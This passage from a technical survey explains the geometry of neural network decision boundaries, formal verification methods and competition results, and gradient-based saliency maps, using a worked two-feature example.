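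From p, the first direction is (1, 4)/√17, which meets the boundary at a distance of 0.606. The only line through p at right angles to it meets the boundary at (2, 0.375), a distance of 1.546 in the direction (4, −1)/√17. In the opposite direction, the line reaches the edge of the box with the label still A. The second direction is parallel to the slanted segment that contains the first crossing, so the second search would never reach the boundary if it were one straight line. The search reaches it because the boundary turns vertical at x₂ = 1. Likewise, many nearby crossings in directions at right angles to the shortest one mean that the boundary bends or that several pieces of it pass close to the image.

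These distances are upper bounds, for two reasons. Each search is local and can miss a closer crossing. The procedure is also greedy. It takes the shortest direction first and never revises that choice, which can make later distances longer than necessary. For example, the two diagonals from p, (1, 1)/√2 and (−1, 1)/√2, are perpendicular and meet the boundary at distances of 0.707 and 1.061, while the greedy search's second direction meets it at 1.546. With thousands of features, finding the best set of 50 directions is computationally infeasible, so the boundary may be close in more directions than the measurements show.

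### How the distance grows

The table gives the accuracy of an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one after each input is shifted a fixed L2 distance along the first or tenth direction.

| Length of change | Ordinary, 1st | Ordinary, 10th | Adversarially trained, 1st | Adversarially trained, 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.25% | 95.25% | 90.83% | 90.83% |
| 0.1 | 51.43% | 83.82% | 86.29% | 90.83% |
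| 0.25 | 1.91% | 10.48% | 79.93% | 90.83% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 65.40% | 87.20% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 36.33% | 73.57% |

For the ordinary network, a step of length 0.25 changes most labels, even along the tenth direction. Adversarial training moves the boundary farther from the inputs. The paper's introduction says that this distance increases, and the accuracies are consistent with that, although the abstract can be read as saying the opposite because it refers to how much distances and curvatures "reduce".

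The distance kept growing as the number of directions rose to 50, but less than proportionally, and most of the growth came over the first few directions. The average distance along random directions between the axes also rose smoothly. Paiton and colleagues take this as evidence against the older ideas that adversarial examples are isolated points and that the boundary comes close to an image only in sharp spikes.

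The evidence for CIFAR-10 is good, but the reported averages probably understate the distance to the boundary across all directions. The team counted only crossings that were valid images, which they found in at least 40% of the sampled directions for the ordinary network and at least 60% for the adversarially trained one. The boundary tends to be farther away in the directions they left out. The same selection at p would leave out exactly half of the directions, which reach the edge of the box without meeting the boundary. The other half meet it at an average distance of 0.99.

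The selection was much stricter on MNIST. 90% of the ordinary network's crossings in six-dimensional spaces around the digits fell outside the pixel range. The optimiser found fewer than 30 directions for over 95% of the images. The claim that the boundary stays close throughout a large subspace is therefore much weaker for MNIST.

### What 100 random directions can support

A sample of 100 directions is large enough to estimate an average. For one image, Paiton and colleagues drew ten separate samples from the 50-dimensional space, and the mean distance was 0.0933 with a standard deviation of only 0.0007.

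Random directions can miss the shortest distance to the boundary. If none of 100 random directions meets the boundary within a distance r, then, with 95% confidence, fewer than about 3% of the directions in the sampled space do, because 0.97¹⁰⁰ is just under 0.05. But some directions may still meet it within r, and an attacker needs only one and does not choose it at random.

In high dimensions, the share of directions that lead to a nearby boundary can be too small to find by random sampling. Suppose the boundary near a CIFAR-10 image were flat and 1 unit away. A step in a random direction in the full space of 3,072 pixel values would typically have to be more than 50 units long to reach it, and the chance that a 2-unit step would reach it is below 10⁻¹⁹⁰. The team therefore first used attacks to find a space worth sampling.

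Binary search needs two endpoints with different labels, so it can miss a change of label even along a sampled direction. No number of such searches can certify that a region contains no change of label. For example, p and the point directly above it on the edge of the box, (0.5, 3), both have label A. A search that compared only these two inputs would find no change of label, although the label between them is B from x₂ = 1.375 to 2.625.

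### Curvature and neighbouring classes

Let F be the difference between two logits, so that F = 0 on the boundary between their classes. At a boundary point, the curvature in a unit direction v along the boundary is, up to sign,

vᵀHv / ‖∇F‖,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of F. The shape operator is a linear map that combines these values for all directions. Its eigenvalues, the principal curvatures, describe how the boundary bends along a set of perpendicular directions. A sphere of radius r is a simple check: with F = x₁² + … + x_d² − r², H is twice the identity matrix and ‖∇F‖ = 2r, so the curvature is 1/r in every direction.

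This measure is almost useless for a ReLU network because F is affine within each activation region, so H is zero there. F bends only at the folds between regions, where its second derivative does not exist. The example network's boundary turns a corner at (2, 1) but has zero curvature on both sides of it. Paiton and colleagues therefore trained networks with ELU, a smoother activation function, for this part of the study.

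They measured curvature for 50 images and up to ten attack directions each. Every boundary point had principal curvatures of both signs, so the boundary curves like a saddle, bending one way in some directions and the opposite way in others. The boundary was more curved near adversarial examples than between pairs of test images, and more within the attack directions than within random ones. Adversarial training made it flatter. Training method affected curvature more than architecture did, although the check on the larger network used only ten images.

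The team also says that earlier curvature formulas are wrong, and tests them on spheres. One formula does fail badly. But the errors reported for the formula that Poole and colleagues published in 2016 are exactly what one extra eigenvalue of zero, belonging to the direction perpendicular to the boundary, would produce. All its other eigenvalues are correct. One extra zero hardly matters in 3,072 dimensions, so this test is no reason to discard results based on their formula.

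Adversarial training also changed which classes lie nearby. The entropy of the neighbouring labels is higher when more classes appear in more equal shares. For ResNet-50, it rose for eight of the ten classes. It went from 1.41 to 1.98 for deer but fell from 1.74 to 1.39 for ships. For the larger network, it rose for only six classes, and only slightly for some of them. Part of the rise may come from distance, because 50 directions extend farther from the image in an adversarially trained network and so are more likely to reach other classes.

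### The volume of the boundary

A boundary with many folds has a larger surface area than a smooth one. That area is hard to measure directly in high dimensions, but the volume of a thin layer around the boundary is easier to measure. A layer that extends a small distance ε to each side has a volume of about 2ε times the surface area. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, estimate this volume by drawing random inputs and counting how many change label under an FGSM attack of size ε.

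In the example network, the "surface" is a length, and the boundary's segments add up to 7.12. The layer within 0.01 of the boundary has an area of about 0.142, or 1.2% of the box. About 1,190 of 100,000 random inputs should therefore fall in the layer. Converting that share back into a length gives roughly 7.1.

The sampling error depends on the number of inputs drawn, not on the dimension. With 100,000 inputs, the chance that the estimated share is off by 0.01 or more is a few in a billion. An error of 0.01 is still large if the true share is 0.012, as here, so a thin layer needs a tighter bound. FGSM adds an error that more sampling cannot remove. If FGSM misses a nearby boundary, the method counts the input as outside the layer, so it estimates a lower bound on the layer's volume. FGSM also uses L∞ distance, whereas the volume formula requires L2. Burfitt and colleagues argue that the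 ratio between the two is nearly constant for randomly oriented flat boundaries in high dimensions, but training does not orient boundaries at random.

They tested how volume relates to accuracy by varying dropout, a training method that randomly switches units off, on three image datasets. For convolutional networks, the volume near the training images was smallest at or just below the dropout rate with the best test accuracy, but the volume around boundary points between training images of different classes generally rose with dropout. For fully connected networks, the pattern varied with the dataset and the training algorithm. The abstract's claim that volume is "inversely proportional" to accuracy for convolutional networks is stronger than these results support.

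### Sensitivity need not peak at the boundary

Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki (2026) prove in *Dynamics to decision* that searching for inputs where a network's output changes fastest can fail to find the decision boundary. They measure this sensitivity by the largest singular value of the Jacobian, which is the highest rate at which the outputs can change per unit of movement in the input.

Their simplest case has two equally common classes, each a round Gaussian cloud of the same width. Let r be the signed distance from the ideal boundary and α a constant that grows with the separation of the clouds. An ideally trained network gives one class the probability 1/(1 + e^(−αr)), which changes fastest at the boundary, where r = 0. If the network was trained with cross-entropy, the logit behind this probability is αr, whose slope is α everywhere. If it was trained with a squared error that pushes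 the logit towards ±1, the logit is tanh(αr/2), which is steepest at the boundary. The boundary is the same in all these cases.

With three evenly spaced classes, even the probabilities can be misleading about where the boundary is. At a boundary point, two classes share the highest probability, a. If a is above about 0.379, sensitivity peaks there. If a is between 1/3 and about 0.379, which happens near the point where all three classes meet, sensitivity is lower on the boundary than just beside it. Both patterns also appeared in small trained networks.

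The example network shows a similar mismatch, although it isn't ideally trained for any data. At (2, 0.5), on the boundary, f has a slope of 1. At (0.5, 1.2), where f = 0.7 and the label is clearly A, the slope is √17, or about 4.1. Converting f to a probability gives slopes of 0.25 and 0.91, so the output is still more sensitive at the input away from the boundary.

### Decision boundary maps

A decision boundary map is a picture of a classifier's labels across a whole dataset. The program projects the data onto a plane, usually with t-SNE or UMAP, which are designed to keep similar inputs close together. It then trains an inverse projection that turns any point of the plane back into an input. For each pixel, it constructs the corresponding input, runs the classifier on it and colours the pixel by the label.

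The map shows a curved surface through the input space rather than an exact slice. Wang and Telea, in *Fundamental Limitations of Inverse Projections and Decision Maps*, found that this surface is two-dimensional however many features the data have. The lines on the map show only where the surface cuts the real boundary. In one test with three features, a decision tree assigned the same label to two separate regions, and only one of three mapping methods showed both. The choice of surface therefore affects what the map shows, and *Investigating desirable properties of inverse projections* reports that different inverse projections give significantly different maps of the same model. Wang, Dennig and colleagues, in *LCIP*, let the user move the surface through the data space.

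The map also distorts what it does show. Machado, Behrisch and Telea (2024), in *Exploring Classifiers with Differentiable Decision Boundary Maps*, point out that distances on the map do not match distances between inputs, that neighbouring pixels may stand for inputs that are not neighbours, and that a confident-looking area may be far from any training data. They used DeepFool to estimate each pixel's real distance to the boundary and found that some areas were very close to it despite looking safely inside a region. Adding ten mislabelled examples from such an area to a training set of 5,000 visibly changed the map. DeepFool can overestimate distances, as it does at p, so other areas may also be closer to the boundary than they look.

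One quality score is the round-trip error, the difference between an input and its reconstruction after projection and inverse projection. Another is map accuracy, the share of data points that land on a pixel whose label matches the classifier's label for that point. *ShapDBM* (Watkin, Archambault and Telea, 2026) also computes precision and recall for each class, and compares maps built from pixel values with maps built from Shapley values, which score how much each feature contributes to the classifier's output.

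| Dataset | Classifier's accuracy | Map accuracy, pixel values | Map accuracy, Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.6% | 96.8% | 91.8% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 95.3% | 25.3% | 85.4% |
| CIFAR-4 (four CIFAR-10 classes) | 89.9% | 49.4% | 44.4% |

The pixel-based map of SVHN breaks into many small islands, which a reader could easily blame on the classifier, although it is right 95% of the time. Using Shapley values removes most of this fragmentation for SVHN, but takes about 21 hours of computing. It does not do the same for CIFAR-4, where the reconstructed images do not resemble the originals under either method. Watkin and colleagues argue that this is acceptable because a map should describe the classifier rather than the data. But the colours then show how the classifier labels blurred images that it may never receive in use. Map accuracy does not reveal this problem because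 it is measured only at pixels where data points land, not in the gaps between clusters, where many of the boundary lines run.

A map can still suggest something to test. The SVHN map showed separate zones for light and dark versions of the digits 3 and 7. Watkin and colleagues retrained the network with those two digits filtered to keep only edges, and accuracy rose by 1.3%. The gain would be convincing if they filtered only training images, but filtering test images by their true class would give the network information about the correct label.

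## Proving a label over a whole region

Searches and samples can miss a change of label between the inputs they test. A verifier can rule out such a change with bounds on f that hold throughout a region. If the lower bound is above zero, every input in the region has label A, and if the upper bound is zero or less, every input has label B.

### Interval bounds

The simplest method replaces every number in the network with a range. A program starts with the range of each input feature, computes the range of each unit's sum, sets any negative endpoint to zero at the ReLU, and continues layer by layer to the output.

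Take the box of L∞ radius r around p = (0.5, 0.75), with r between 0.25 and 1.25. The first unit outputs at most 0.5 + r, the second at most r − 0.25, and the third is off. Hence

f ≥ 2 − (0.5 + r) − 4(r − 0.25) = 2.5 − 5r,

which is positive whenever r is below 0.5. This proves label A for every L∞ radius below 0.5, and no method could prove more, because at r = 0.5 the corner (1, 1.25) has f = 0 and label B. All inputs within L2 distance r of p also lie in the box, so the boundary is at least 0.5 away in L2 distance too. The best attack put it at most 0.606 away.

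Interval bounds are exact here because raising either feature never raises f in this box, so all the units reach their worst values at the same corner. Over the whole domain, the bounds are much looser. The three units output 0 to 3, 0 to 2 and 0 to 1, which gives a range for f from 2 − 3 − 8 = −9 to 2 + 8 = 10, while the true range is −5 to 2. The bounds are loose because they ignore that the second and third units both depend on x₂. For f to reach 10, the second unit would have to output 0, which needs x₂ ≤ 1, and the third would have to output 1, which needs x₂ = 3.

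### Linear bounds

Linear bound propagation keeps track of shared features by bounding each unit with straight lines instead of fixed numbers. Suppose a unit's sum s lies between l and u. If both have the same sign, the unit is always on or always off, and its output is already affine. If l is negative and u positive, the unit is unstable. For that case Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PREMAP*, give the bounds

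αs ≤ ReLU(s) ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l),

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. The upper line joins the ReLU's values at the two ends of the range. To bound f from above, the program uses the upper line for units with a positive weight and the lower line for units with a negative weight. In a deeper network it starts at the output and substitutes one layer at a time until only input features remain. It then sets each feature to whichever end of its range is worst.

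On the example network, consider the band where x₂ runs from 1.6 to 2.4 and x₁ takes any value in the domain. The second unit is always on. The third unit's sum runs from −0.4 to 0.4, so its upper line is 0.5(x₂ − 1.6). The first unit outputs at least 0. Therefore

f ≤ 2 − 4(x₂ − 1) + 4(x₂ − 1.6) = −0.4.

The x₂ terms cancel, so the whole band has label B. Interval bounds give an upper limit of 2.8 for the same band, which is not enough to prove the label.

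With the best values of α, linear bounds narrow the range over the whole domain from [−9, 10] to [−6.33, 4.67]. Verifiers search for good values by gradient descent. Every α from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so a poor search makes the bound looser but never wrong.

### Splitting until the bounds decide

Suppose we want to prove that f never exceeds 3. This is true, but the upper bound of 4.67 is too loose to show it. Branch and bound splits the problem into two cases, one with a chosen unit off and one with it on, and computes new bounds for each. It splits a case again only if the bounds don't settle it. The search ends at once if it finds an input where f exceeds 3.

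Splitting on the third unit divides the domain at x₂ = 2:

| Region | Interval bounds on f | Linear bounds on f | True range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole domain | −9 to 10 | −6.33 to 4.67 | −5 to 2 |
| Third unit off, x₂ ≤ 2 | −5 to 2 | −5 to 2 | −5 to 2 |
| Third unit on, x₂ ≥ 2 | −9 to 6 | −5 to 2 | −5 to 2 |

One split is enough with linear bounds. In the lower half, the third unit contributes nothing. In the upper half, the second and third units are both on and together contribute −4(x₂ − 1) + 8(x₂ − 2) = 4x₂ − 12, so only the first unit still needs an approximation. Interval bounds still treat the two contributions as independent there, so they would need more splits.

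This split was easy to use because it is also a limit on an input feature. For a unit in a deeper layer, the inputs that turn it on form a region with a complicated shape. Verifiers handle this condition with a multiplier β. In the branch where the unit's sum z is at least zero, subtracting βz from a lower bound leaves a valid lower bound for any β ≥ 0, and a well-chosen β makes the final bound tighter after substitution back to the input. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, is named after these two kinds of adjustable number.

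When every unit in a branch has a fixed state, f is affine on that branch and a linear program finds its exact minimum. Branch and bound is therefore complete for ReLU networks, but N unstable units can produce 2^N branches.

### Why some cases must be hard

Zhang and colleagues cite a 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Turning a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network shows where the difficulty comes from. In 3-SAT, each variable is 0 or 1, and every clause, such as "u or not v or w", must be true. For this clause, ReLU(v − u − w) equals 1 if the clause is false and 0 otherwise. The network's first output can be 1 minus the sum of these units, so it equals 1 only if all the clauses are true.

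The network's inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, so a second output rules those out. It is the sum, over all variables x, of ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), which is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between. An input that makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0 is a solution to the puzzle. A verifier that could always determine quickly whether such an input exists could solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, which most computer scientists believe no program can do.

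Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark in the 2026 verification competition that uses this kind of encoding, with up to 100 variables and one hidden layer. Four tools solved all 100 instances, so NP-completeness is a poor guide to how hard a particular network is to verify. It does imply that every verifier, however well engineered, will fail on some networks.

### Polytopes inside and around a label region

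A verifier gives a yes-or-no answer about a region chosen beforehand. Preimage approximation instead describes which inputs in a region produce a given output. The preimage of a label is its label region. In *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks*, Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska (2023) built polytopes (bounded convex polyhedra) that provably lie inside the preimage. Their later method, PREMAP, can also build polytopes that cover it.

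Both kinds come from the linear bounds. If L(x) is a lower bound on f, then f is at least zero wherever L is, so the inputs with L(x) ≥ 0 form a polytope with label A, except that inputs on its edge, which take up no area, may tie and have label B. If U(x) is an upper bound on f, every input with label A satisfies U(x) ≥ 0, so this inequality gives a polytope that contains all of them. With more than two classes, there is one inequality for each rival label.

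Over the example's whole domain, the lower bound L = 1.25 − 0.75x₁ − (8/3)x₂ proves label A on a triangle of area 1, out of the label's total area of 5. Splitting on the third unit raises the proved area to 2. After this split, upper bounds with α = 1 give polytopes of total area 6.125 that cover label A. Together, the bounds prove that label A occupies between 2 and 6.125 of the domain's 12 units of area. Splitting on the first unit as well raises the proved area to 3, and also splitting on the second raises it to the full 5.

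A well-chosen box can do better than the first split. Where x₁ runs from −1 to 1 and x₂ from 0 to 1.25, interval bounds give f ≥ 2 − 1 − 4·0.25 = 0. The box therefore lies within label A and touches the decision boundary only at the corner (1, 1.25). Its area is 2.5, half the area of label A.

PREMAP chooses its splits to increase the proved volume quickly. At each step it takes the region with the largest estimated gap between the preimage and the polytope, and splits it on a feature or a hidden unit. Among hidden units, it gives priority to those that divide the region most evenly. It also tunes α and β to enlarge the polytope rather than to improve the worst-case value of f. Splitting on features works better when there are few input features. On one cart-balancing controller, it needed 3 polytopes, while splitting on units needed 106. Image classifiers have too many features for this,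 so PREMAP splits on units for them.

The table gives results for polytopes inside the preimage. The last two rows cover inputs within an L∞ distance of one digit.

| Network | Inputs | Hidden units | Polytopes | Estimated share of preimage covered | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle parking | 2 | 20 | 4 | 94.5% | 1.1 |
| VCAS (collision avoidance) | 4 | 21 | 15 | 90.8% | 10.8 |
| Dubinsrejoin (aircraft control) | 8 | 2 × 256 | 677 | 75.0% | 590 |
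| MNIST, distance 0.07 | 784 | 6 × 100 | 40 | 75.6% | 29 |
| MNIST, distance 0.09 | 784 | 6 × 100 | 563 | 75.1% | 366 |

An exact method took 3,175 seconds on the first network and 6,363 on the second. PREMAP is far faster because it stops once it has covered a target share of the preimage, which was 90% for these two networks and 75% for the others. The multiplier β matters most in the hardest case, MNIST at distance 0.09. Without β, the program had covered only 16.5% of the preimage when it stopped.

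### What the volumes prove

Every input inside one of these polytopes provably has the stated label, but the shares in the table are estimated from random samples. On one MNIST task with an L∞ limit of 0.04, α,β-CROWN had no answer after about 267 seconds, while PREMAP produced two polytopes in 3 seconds that covered 100% of the region "up to sampling error". The PREMAP result is not a robustness certificate, because the samples could all miss a small area with another label.

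Exact volumes can also support claims such as "at least 90% of this region has label A". The 2023 algorithm uses sampling to decide when the polytopes are probably large enough, then computes their exact volume before it reports that the property holds. Zhang and colleagues explain in the 2023 paper that sampled estimates cannot give a sound guarantee. The algorithm printed in the PREMAP paper reports success on the estimate alone, so it gives only statistical evidence, although the soundness proof in the appendix still assumes the exact volume. The difference between an estimate and the exact volume matters for two of the paper's three examples, which aim for 90% and report exactly 90.0%. The third, for VCAS, reports 90.8% after 5.6 seconds.

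*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) presents the successor tool, PREMAP2, which handles convolutional networks and can attach confidence intervals to its results to show the sampling error. It can also weight inputs by how likely they are, whereas a share by volume treats every input in the box as equally likely, which is rarely true of real data.

### Randomised smoothing

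Bound propagation needs the network's weights, and its bounds get looser as the network gets deeper. Randomised smoothing needs only the network's output labels, so it works on classifiers of any size, but it certifies a smoothed version of the network instead of the original. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to an input x many times, runs the original network on each noisy copy, and returns the most common label.

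If label A has probability q under this noise, and q is above one half, the smoothed classifier gives A to every input within L2 distance σΦ⁻¹(q) of x, where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For a flat boundary at distance D, the noise crosses it with probability 1 − Φ(D/σ), so q = Φ(D/σ) and the formula gives D. A flat boundary is the worst case, so the radius holds for boundaries of any shape.

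At p, with σ = 0.25, about 99.2% of noisy copies have label A, which gives a radius of about 0.61. (This calculation also uses the formula for f outside the domain.) In practice nobody knows q exactly, so a program uses samples to compute a lower bound on it with, say, 99.9% confidence. Each certificate therefore has up to a 0.1% chance of relying on a bound that is too high. Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies in a sample have label A, the certified radius at that confidence is only about 3.8σ.

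Adding more noise can allow larger certified radii, but it also changes the classifier. The input (−0.5, 2) has f = −2 and label B, and it lies in a narrow strip between the two regions labeled A. With σ = 1, only about 42% of its noisy copies have label B, so the smoothed classifier returns A. A certificate for the smoothed classifier therefore proves nothing about the original network. Anyone who relies on the certificate has to deploy the smoothed classifier, which runs the network many times for each decision.

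### The verification competition

VNN-COMP compares verifiers on shared networks, properties and hardware. Verifiers earn 10 points for a correct answer and lose 150 for a wrong one. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) ranked seven tools in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, with α,β-CROWN first. There were thirteen tools in 2026. Most combine some form of bound propagation with branch and bound, often on a graphics processor. NeuralSAT also uses a technique from logic solvers, recording combinations of on/off neuron states that led to a contradiction so that it doesn't try them again.

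The main track had 24 benchmarks with 467 networks and 3,373 instances. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 instances, or 93.8%, proving 1,982 properties and finding violations of 1,182. Vibecheck came second with 3,108 instances solved and no incorrect results. Its two developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. PyRAT and NeuralSAT each solved just under 80% of the instances.

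SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, looks for violations with PGD, then computes linear bounds without splitting. The table compares it with α,β-CROWN on six benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Kind of network | Parameters | Inputs | Solved by SuperSimple | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | fully connected | 13,000 | 5 | 49.5% | 100% |
| safeNLP (sentences) | fully connected | 4,000 | 30 | 76.2% | 100% |
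| CIFAR-100 | residual | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 16.5% | 80% |
| TinyImageNet | residual | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 17.5% | 88.5% |
| VGG16 | convolutional | 138 million | 150,528 | 0% | 100% |
| ViT | vision transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 0% | 61.5% |

Across the whole track, SuperSimple found 1,007 violations, nearly as many as α,β-CROWN, but proved only 544 properties. It solved nothing on several benchmarks, so splitting does not explain the entire gap. Still, a standard attack finds most of the violations in these benchmarks, and the difficult part is proving that a property has none.

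The number of parameters in a network does not reliably predict how hard its properties are to verify. VGG16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the transformers, but some of its 18 properties let only a single pixel change. These percentages also don't measure how many ordinary images a verifier can handle, because for CIFAR-100 and the transformers, the benchmark's organisers removed images that simple linear bounds could already verify.

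Another benchmark shows what unsolved instances cost. It draws on networks trained to be easy to certify. For two CIFAR-10 networks, α,β-CROWN first spent up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images at an L∞ limit of 2/255:

| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided | Possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% | 66.0–72.6% |
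| Wider | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% | 60.3–74.6% |

The standard network has the higher certified accuracy, but the wider one may be more robust, because the verifier left more of the wider network's images undecided. The competition itself used 60 instances from six such networks, weighted toward hard cases, and α,β-CROWN solved 38 of them.

### Answers that nobody can check

The competition's count of verified properties includes unproved answers, because a tool can earn points for a correct "holds" without proving it. SobolBox samples the network's outputs, refines the extremes it finds, and answers "holds" if the range between them contains no violation. It received credit for 204 of these answers, which its developer describes as "high-confidence but unsound". NNV and n2v also include methods with only probabilistic guarantees.

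The transformer benchmark is especially vulnerable to this problem. Its designers removed almost every image for which an attack succeeded, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers. A tool called ACT received credit for proving all 200 properties, 77 more than α,β-CROWN, but a program that always answered "holds" would have earned the same score. ACT also had ten incorrect results on other benchmarks, so its lead here needs independent confirmation.

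Even a sound method can be implemented incorrectly. NeuralSAT had 94 incorrect results, and Agate had 955, partly because of a late bug in its handling of counterexamples. These totals include missing counterexamples as well as wrong answers. α,β-CROWN had one incorrect result, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden violations. Ladner and colleagues name machine-checkable proofs for "holds" answers as a longer-term goal.

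### Violations near the boundary

The example network shows why the 2026 rule requires a counterexample to lie exactly inside the permitted region. In the box of L∞ radius 0.49999 around p, the smallest value of f is 0.00005, so every input there has label A. The input (1, 1.25) has label B but lies 0.00001 outside the box. A check that allowed an error of 0.0001 in the input would wrongly accept it as a counterexample.

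The tolerance of 0.0001 now applies only to outputs. The corner (0.99999, 1.24999) is inside the box, and f there is 0.00005, which is within the tolerance. A tool that submitted this corner as a counterexample would therefore get full points, as would a tool that proved the property. The organisers accept such contradictions because rounding can produce them.

Computers store numbers with limited precision. Between 1 and 2, the 32-bit numbers that most networks use are about 10⁻⁷ apart, and adding the same terms in a different order can round the total differently. If f is closer to zero than the rounding error, two correct programs can give the same input different labels. Re-running counterexamples in one fixed environment makes the organisers' verdict reproducible, but another program or processor may still label an input very close to the boundary differently.

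Rounding can also affect "holds" answers. Many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, so if the lower bound on the margin is only 10⁻⁹, rounding in the deployed network may still change the label. A bound of 0.1 on a small network is much larger than the likely rounding error. PyRAT's developers say its bounds account for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. For other verifiers, the margin is worth reporting along with the answer.

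## Saliency maps: scoring input features from gradients

A verifier can prove that every input in a box around p has label A, but the proof does not show which features matter most. Saliency maps are meant to identify these features by scoring each one's influence on one output. For images, software usually displays the scores as a heatmap over the pixels. The maps take little compute, and some need only a single gradient. But a map contains only the scores, so it does not provide an input with another label or locate the decision boundary.

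### Gradients and averaged gradients

The plain gradient map scores feature i by g_i, or its absolute value, where g is the gradient of f at x. At p = (0.5, 0.75) the scores are (−1, 0). The pullback metric's importance scores are computed from the same derivatives.

In a linear model, g_i is the weight of feature i, and a feature with value x_i adds x_i·g_i to the total. Gradient times input uses the same product to score each input feature of a network. At p, the scores are (−0.5, 0).

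Both maps can miss a feature whose effect has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays there. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets a score of zero even though the output depends only on x.

SmoothGrad adds Gaussian noise to the input many times and averages the gradients. Apart from sampling error, this average is the exact gradient of a smoothed network whose output at x is the average of f over the noise, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) show in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. (This is no longer true if the program averages absolute values, as some versions do.) At p, the noise pushes some copies above x₂ = 1, where f has a slope of −4 in x₂, so x₂ gets a score after all. Its size depends on the standard deviation of the noise:

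- With 0.1, the map is (−1.00, −0.02).
- With 0.25, it is (−0.98, −0.63).
- With 0.5, it is (−0.84, −1.18), which ranks x₂ first.

Grad-CAM makes a coarse heatmap for one class from the last convolutional layer of an image classifier, which outputs a stack of coarse grids. It weights each grid by the average gradient of the class's logit over that grid, adds up the weighted grids and sets negative totals to zero. The example network has no convolutional layer, so Grad-CAM does not apply to it.

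### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan's own method compares x with a baseline x′, such as a black image, and averages the gradient along the straight line between them:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

For 1 − ReLU(1 − x) with baseline 0 and x = 2, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. The average slope is ½, so the score is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the full change in the output.

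The exact scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. This holds because f changes along the line at a rate equal to the sum of (x_i − x′_i)·∂f/∂x_i over all features, and integrating this rate gives the total change. Programs approximate the integral with 20 to 300 gradients, and comparing the sum of their scores with f(x) − f(x′) is a quick way to check whether they used enough gradients.

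Sundararajan and colleagues show that integrated gradients also satisfy these axioms:

- **Sensitivity (a):** if x and x′ differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a nonzero score. This follows from completeness.
- **Sensitivity (b):** a feature on which f does not depend gets a score of zero.
- **Implementation invariance:** two networks that compute the same function get the same scores.
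- **Linearity:** the scores for a·f₁ + b·f₂ are a times the scores for f₁ plus b times those for f₂.
- **Symmetry:** if swapping two features never changes f, and the two have equal values in x and in x′, they get equal scores.

Any other path that moves each feature from its value in x′ to its value in x without reversing direction would also satisfy completeness and the first four axioms, but the straight line is the only single path that also guarantees symmetry. Shapley values satisfy all these properties too. They are computed by switching the features from baseline to actual value one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the change that each feature's switch causes. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients give (1, 0) and Shapley values give (½, ½). Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between these results "somewhat subjective".

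The choice of baseline matters as well. These are the integrated gradients at p for three baselines:

| Baseline | f at the baseline | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 2 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| (1, 1.5), the centre of the box | −1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| (0.5, 3), directly above p | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each sum equals f(p) minus f at the baseline, so all three maps pass the check. In the second row, x₂ matters four times as much as x₁. In the third, both scores are zero, although the label changes from A to B and back along the path from (0.5, 3) to p. The slopes are 4 and −4 over equal distances, so they cancel.

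### What the scores at p leave out

Integrated gradients with baseline (0, 0) and the plain gradient both give x₂ no weight. A deletion test, which sets a feature to its baseline value and reruns the network, seems to confirm this. Setting x₂ to 0 leaves f at 1.5, while setting x₁ to 0 raises it to 2.

Although x₂ has a score of zero, raising it by 0.625 brings f to zero, the decision boundary, and changes the label to B. x₁ would have to rise further, by 1.5, to have the same effect.

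All three calculations are correct. The gradient describes very small changes, integrated gradients describe the line from (0, 0) to p, and the deletion test describes a move down to x₂ = 0. Like DeepFool's search from p, they never evaluate the network above x₂ = 1, where the second hidden unit is on.

### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that this kind of failure is general. The theorem assumes that the method is complete and linear, and that the class of possible models contains piecewise linear functions with enough pieces. Neural networks easily meet this last condition.

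An additive model is a sum of one function per feature, f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d). For such a model, linearity requires each feature to get the score it would get if its function were the whole model. Completeness then fixes that score at f_i(x_i) − f_i(x′_i).

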